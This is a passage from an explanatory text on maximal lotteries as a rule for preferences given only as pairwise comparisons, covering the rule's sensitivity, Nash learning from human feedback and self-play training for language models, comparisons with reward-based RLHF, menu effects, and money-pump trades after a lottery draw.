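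Christiano proposed the rule for training AI systems in *Optimizing with comparisons*. He treats the comparison function C(a, a′) as the payoff of the game. One system plays both sides by producing two outputs, and training makes outputs like the first more likely to beat the second. An evolutionary version scores each candidate by comparing it with others in the current population. He argues that if either process settles, it settles at the equilibrium. He calls the equilibrium the only possibly sensible solution for preferences given as comparisons, but adds that it may not be sensible.

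### Whether the probabilities make sense

The agent chooses C half the time, although the Kemeny ordering puts C below both A and B. C's share is large because the mixture must not lose to A, and C beats A only narrowly. B loses to A by 6 and C beats A by 2, so the mixture needs three times as much C as B to break even against A. If the agent had approved C over A eight times out of ten instead of six, the probabilities would be 1/4 for A and 3/8 each for B and C, so the two extra approvals would make the agent less likely to choose C.

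Small changes in the other direction have an even larger effect. If the agent had split its answers evenly between A and C, any mixture of the two that gives A a probability of at least 40 percent would be an equilibrium. If it had approved A six times out of ten, it would choose A every time. Two changed answers out of sixty can therefore reduce C's probability from 1/2 to 0.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds a similar problem when using the rule to compare AI models. In its example, one model beats both rivals in one population, while the three form a cycle in another. The lottery depends heavily on how we combine the two populations, even when no majority verdict reverses. The paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over all plausible combinations.

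The rule can also give a poor option a high probability. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently and unanimously, except that it approves the last over the first by 6 answers to 4. The equilibrium rule gives the first option a probability of 5/11, the second 1/11 and the last 5/11. If the narrow approval was a mistake, the agent will choose its worst option 45 percent of the time. Reversing that one approval would rank the first option above all the others. The rule therefore makes more sense when a cycle reflects a real conflict, such as disagreement between groups of people, than when it comes from a careless answer.

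Christiano defends the mixture by arguing that nothing in it can be reliably improved on. Choosing B may look like a mistake, since the agent approved A over it eight times out of ten. But B does better than A when we compare both with C. In general, for any option x in the mixture and any other option y, there is some plausible option z that x does better against than y does. The reason is that every option in the mixture has an average margin of exactly zero against the mixture, and no option has a higher one. So y can't do better than x against everything in the mixture. (It could do equally well, as an exact copy of x would.)

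This is a good reason never to choose D, but it doesn't support the particular probabilities. An agent that always chose A could give the same defence, because neither B nor C does better than A against all three options in the cycle. We need the probabilities only for the stronger claim that nothing beats the mixture on average.

Christiano also thinks the equilibrium is good enough for most purposes when people say only which action is better, not by how much. His own bridge example shows the risk. Crossing wins the comparison, so there is no cycle, and the equilibrium rule selects crossing even though the bridge might collapse.

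### Nash learning from human feedback

Christiano expected his proposal to matter most for training on human feedback. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method of this kind for language models. It works as follows:

1. Train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can start as an ordinary language model instructed to compare answers, and then learn from people's choices.
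2. Have the language model write one response to a prompt and an opponent write another. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the model as it was before this training.
3. Reward the first response according to its predicted chance of winning. Subtract a penalty if the model has become more likely to write it than it was at the start.
4. Adjust the model so that well-rewarded responses become more likely, and repeat.

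The main difference from reward-based training is that the opponent changes as the model learns. Suppose a model starts by choosing A, B, C and D equally often. A has the highest win rate, 67.5 percent, so the model learns to choose it more. Training with a fixed reward would keep increasing A's share, as would direct preference optimisation, which according to Stanford's chapter favours responses with a high average win rate against the starting model. With a changing opponent, C does better once A becomes common, then B, then A again.

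The model may therefore keep cycling. Its average behaviour over training can still approach the equilibrium, but to use that average, developers would have to store many past versions of a very large model. Blending the opponent with the starting model solves this in theory. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the method, the latest model itself approaches an equilibrium. After T steps, their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to 1/T.

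However, the equilibrium it approaches belongs to a game that includes the penalty. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where μ is the starting model, P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π, and τ is the strength of the penalty. There is only one such solution, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better actions but don't always choose the best. It can differ noticeably from the original mixture. For the sixty answers, with equal starting probabilities and τ = 0.1, the model would choose A about 44 percent of the time and C about 37 percent, so A would replace C as the most likely choice.

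### Comparisons with reward-based training

Munos and colleagues argue that their method better reflects differences between people. Suppose 32 percent of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 34 percent prefer 1 to 3, and 34 percent prefer 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores response 1 slightly higher than the rest, so a system that only maximised this reward would always produce it. The equilibrium gives probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 percent to responses 1, 2 and 3. The contrast would usually be smaller in practice, because RLHF normally also penalises moving away from the starting model. With a strong enough penalty, such a small difference in reward would change the model's choices only slightly.

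The two methods can also favour different responses when people's answers fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose there are two styles of response. The cautious style always has a utility of 0, while the bold style has a utility of 10 on 30 percent of prompts and −1 on the rest. The bold style has the higher average utility, 2.3, but people would prefer it only about 49 percent of the time. Reward-based training therefore favours the bold style, while Nash learning favours the cautious one. Which is right depends on whether the fitted utilities measure how much people care, and we can't determine that from comparisons alone.

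Another argument is that a reward model can become outdated as the language model changes, because a response's reward depends on which other responses people compared it with. A preference model estimates how many people prefer one response to another, and other responses don't affect that number. Developers could therefore keep the same preference model and add new data to it. But with limited data, its predictions will still be less accurate for unfamiliar responses.

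Munos and colleagues tried twelve versions of their method on summarising Reddit posts and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the results:

| Training method | How often the judge preferred it to RLHF |
|---|---|
| Opponent mostly the current model (best version) | 59.8% |
| Opponent an even blend of current and starting models | 50.1% |
| Opponent always the current model | 48.9% |
| Opponent always the starting model | 14.8% |

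Only five of the twelve versions beat RLHF more than half the time, and picking the best one afterwards probably exaggerates its advantage. The researchers say they were not trying to show that either method is superior. They had not tuned each method separately, and their preference model and reward model may have differed in quality. The judge's verdicts also contain a cycle, though the margins are small enough to be noise. RLHF beat training against the current model, which beat the even blend, which beat RLHF.

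According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had already studied the equilibrium as a goal for learning from preferences. Munos and colleagues analysed the case where the preference model is known and the system can keep producing new responses. Ye and colleagues (2024) also covered learning from a fixed dataset.

### Self-play with one learner

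Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplified the game. Training two models against each other is often unstable, and both have to fit in memory. But two learners that start out identical and follow the same rule will stay identical, because the game is symmetric. One learner can therefore play both sides. The practical version repeats four steps:

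1. Let the current policy act once from beginning to end.
2. Compare this attempt with each of the last 10 to 100 attempts, and use its win rate as the reward.
3. Update the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Add the attempt to the list and remove the oldest.

In theory, the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium as training continues. The average converges faster if one policy clearly beats all the others, so an agent with consistent preferences doesn't lose much by using a method that also allows cycles.

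Swamy and colleagues combined the preferences of three groups over three options in various proportions, so that the combined preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually learned to choose one option every time. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with comparisons that always favoured finishing a little further round a circle, much like the preferences of the people who wanted to move anticlockwise around the lake. During training, the robot's finishing points traced full circles.

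On robot tasks where a hidden reward determined the comparisons, self-play matched or beat a reward model that the researchers kept updating. When they made some comparisons wrong at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks. It had no reward model to average out the errors. A method that treats contradictions as noise can average them out, which is an advantage when they are noise.

They did not test the method on language models, where it would take more compute. The list of past attempts works only when every attempt is at the same task. A language model would therefore have to write at least two responses to each prompt to get a score, whereas a reward model can score a single response.

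### Changing the menu

If the agent can choose only between A and B, the equilibrium rule always picks A. Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 1/6, although the agent's opinion of A and B hasn't changed. The rule therefore violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a three-voter example in which a new option raises another's probability from 0 to 1/3.

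A utility maximiser would never do this. But C is relevant here, because the agent approves it over A and so no longer has an undisputed favourite. Options that the mixture already beats don't change the equilibrium. Replacing D with E therefore leaves it as it was, although the same replacement moved A from first to last among the original three under least squares.

### Drawing lots for important decisions

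Someone choosing between three irreversible operations might reasonably refuse to draw lots. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, accept that many people would see a random choice of president as a failure of democracy. They think lotteries suit frequent, lower-stakes decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many such decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out.

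They also point out that the rule draws lots only when no option beats all the others, and that real elections usually have such a winner. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a winner of this kind existed in 98 percent of cases with three options and 59 percent with fifty. When there is none, the lottery still usually includes only a few options, fewer than four on average in simulations with up to 30 options.

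An agent could also treat the probabilities as shares of time or money, for example by spending half its budget on project C, a third on A and a sixth on B. This avoids chance, but many options can't be divided, and approving one whole project over another doesn't determine how the agent would compare parts of them.

### Trades after the draw

The equilibrium protects the agent only against alternatives fixed before the draw. After the draw, the dean can make the same offers as in Gustafsson's lottery, charging a fee to exchange the drawn contract for one the agent approves over it. An agent that applies the rule again to these two contracts will accept, because with two options the rule always picks the one the agent approves over the other. The dean can therefore lead the agent round the cycle as before.

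Drawing again from all three contracts doesn't help. Suppose they all remain available, each exchange costs $20, and the fee is too small to affect the margins. An agent that draws again every week will change contracts with probability

1 − (1/9 + 1/36 + 1/4) = 11/18,

and so pay about $12.22 a week on average without improving its chances.

The agent can prevent this by drawing once and keeping the result. It could reach the same decision by applying the rule to whole plans at the outset, as Dudík and colleagues do with policies, because drawing once gives the same chances without the fees. But it must then refuse later trades that it approves, the difficulty Gustafsson raised about resolute choice. A language model could similarly go from A to C to B and back to A, though without fees, if a user keeps asking it to replace its answer with one people would prefer.
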